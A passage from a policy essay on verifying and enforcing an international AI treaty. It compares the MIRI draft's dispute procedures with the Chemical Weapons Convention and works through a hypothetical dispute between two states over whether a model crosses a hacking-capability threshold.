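The draft relies first on keeping chips and chipmaking equipment away from countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country, or suppress AI development in those that stayed out. They acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea from doing the same after it left.

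Taiwan is a more peaceful precedent. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. An accused state outside the treaty could accept a single test on the same basis, without joining.

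A party might also try to escape a dispute by withdrawing from the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state must give up or disable all its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues found little precedent for disarming a state as it withdraws, and a government leaving to keep its chips would be unlikely to comply.

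### Whether rivals can verify anything

Some critics think a treaty would fail long before a dispute like this arose. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They point out that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and plan a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see.

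They also expect that China would cheat while American law held American companies to the rules, and that China would gain from any slowdown because it is behind. They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools and talent, and they cite estimates that this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years.

The phishing example is a good argument against a treaty that regulates how people use models. It is weaker against a threshold for training computation, because inspectors can count the chips that a large run needs. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on tracking the same hardware, including chips already sold. As evidence that chips get past current export controls, they cite three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over the destination of servers containing Nvidia chips. Such evasion would weaken a treaty too. Unlike a treaty, export controls do not need China's consent,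 but the United States would not learn from them what China was training on the chips it had.

Supporters of verification also dispute the claim that rivals have no reason to comply. Baker and colleagues argue that extreme shared risks can lead even rival powers to cooperate, as in nuclear arms control. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and call mutual restraint the rational choice for both the United States and China.

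Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes a middle position. He thinks monitoring large training runs is feasible, because data centres are visible and an agreement could require them to produce logs. But monitoring would work only if both countries wanted it. A country that expected a lead in AI to become permanent would have no reason to give its rival warning.

Daley also thinks that better monitoring can create new problems, because analysis that helps inspectors detect more violations also lets them infer more secrets from the same data. The host then restricts access, which leaves more uncertainty, and domestic opponents of the treaty use that uncertainty to demand still more intrusive checks. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that these figures reflected how much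 doubt each government was willing to accept and did not come from seismologists. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

Dodge and Hochberg's historical argument is harder to answer. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War but lacked the will to enforce it, so better detection would not have helped. The United States likewise detected Russia's violation involving the 9M729 missile but could not resolve the dispute. Technical studies often leave out enforcement, as Scher and Thiergart's explicitly does. In Daley's model agreement, the parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be, which would remove one excuse for delay but would not make them willing to act.

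### One dispute on two timetables

Suppose a treaty covers any model that completes at least 50 per cent of an agreed set of hacking tasks. A laboratory in state B offers the public a model that B has not declared. State A's institute tests the model on 100 tasks, and it completes 55 per cent. On 1 March 2030, A complains to the executive council. B replies that its own test gave 46 per cent.

The gap could be due to chance, so the council orders a repeat test. Neutral testers rerun A's method on 600 new tasks and get 56 per cent, with a margin of 4 points either way. The council rules that the model is covered.

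The table applies the deadlines of the Chemical Weapons Convention and of MIRI's draft to this case. Neither text sets deadlines after B's first answer, so the starred dates assume a week for each council decision and two weeks for the test. Neither provides for a repeat test like this one.

| Step | Chemical treaty's deadlines | MIRI draft's deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| A complains | 1 March | 1 March |
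| A has B's answer | 13 March | 6 March |
| Council orders a repeat test* | 20 March | 13 March |
| Testers report* | 3 April | 27 March |
| Council rules* | 10 April | 3 April |

The draft is only a week faster, and that whole week comes from B's shorter deadline for its first answer. Setting deadlines for the council and the testers would make more difference than shortening B's.

At the World Trade Organization, A would normally have to wait until 30 April to request a panel. If the case then took as long as the dispute over information technology products, the ruling would come in July 2032.

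Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match B's model with about 9 per cent less computation by 3 April, 11 per cent less by 10 April and 92 per cent less by July 2032. Recent progress may be faster, since only about three months separated Moonshot's Kimi K3 from the much stronger K3.1 Pro. Even at that pace, a ruling within six weeks could come while the model was still current, but one that took more than two years would probably concern an obsolete model.

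The repeat test would settle nothing if B gave the testers a weakened copy. Suppose A suspects this when it reads B's answer and asks to have the site with 20,000 chips inspected. Under the chemical treaty, A would ask on 13 March. If B learns the location the next day, inspectors must be inside by 19 March and finish by 22 March, and their final report is due by 21 April. Under the draft, A would ask on 6 March, and inspectors could enter by 8 March if the council agrees within a day. In the eleven days between 8 and 19 March, the site could do about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of further training.

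A could save more time by asking for the inspection on 1 March, without waiting for B's answer. On the same assumptions, inspectors would be inside by 7 March under the chemical treaty and by 3 March under the draft.

The procedures also differ in what they can settle and in how B can obstruct them:

| Procedure | Question answered | Who decides | Time | Access needed | How B can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
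| Clarification | How does B explain the evidence? | A judges B's answer | 12 days (chemical treaty) or 5 (draft) | None | Send an empty answer |
| Executive council | What should the members do? | Member governments | No fixed limit | Whatever B supplies | Win enough votes or abstentions, or use a veto under the draft |
| Second-opinion testing | Does the model reach the threshold? | Neutral testers | Days or weeks | The model, with its safeguards off | Withhold it or substitute a weaker one |
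| Trade-style panel | What do the rules mean, and did B break them? | Usually three panellists | 2 to 4 years in the four cases above | Documents | Claim a security exception, or appeal to a body that cannot sit |
| Single-question ruling | Does the rule apply? | One to three experts | 18 to 21 months in two river cases | Documents and measurements | Dispute who should answer |
| Challenge inspection | What is at this site? | Inspectors report, then the council decides | Entry within 5 days of notice (chemical treaty) or 24 hours of approval (draft) | The site and its records | Refuse entry, remove evidence, or use a veto under the draft |
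| Security Council referral | Should the UN act? | Fifteen member states | No fixed limit | None | Rely on a permanent member's veto |

### If B refuses at each step

The next table shows what would happen if B stopped cooperating at different points. The last column gives default rules a treaty could add so that a refusal would have consequences without another vote.

| B refuses to | Chemical treaty | MIRI draft | Possible default |
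|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A's complaint | A can request an inspection at once, or from 30 April a special conference if 65 states agree | A can go to the council from 6 March | The repeat test goes ahead without B's answer |
| Allow a repeat test | The clarification rules do not compel B | The council can require extra monitoring, but only after finding a violation | The model counts as covered until B allows the test |
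| Admit inspectors | B breaks the treaty, but a finding needs 28 of 41 votes | B breaks the treaty, but a finding needs consensus | B must stop all training at the site |
| Obey the ruling | The council can recommend sanctions and take the case to the UN | The council can call for sanctions, require B to give up hardware or recommend protective actions | B loses its vote and its right to buy chips |

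Without the defaults, B's best option if it is guilty is to refuse the test. The dispute would then have no end date, instead of ending on 10 April under the chemical treaty's deadlines, and B could keep using the model. If B refused under the defaults, its model would count as covered from 20 March, three weeks earlier than if B had cooperated.

B would also lose by refusing if its model would really have scored 46 per cent, because the default would cover a model that should be exempt. But B could reverse that in about two weeks by admitting the testers, and until then it would only have to declare the model and accept monitors.

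The defaults would have to take effect without the council's approval. Suppose A is the United States, B is China, and MIRI's draft applies as it stands. China could veto the repeat test, the inspection and any finding that it had broken the treaty by refusing. The United States would still have its own result of 55 per cent and the option of force under Article XII.
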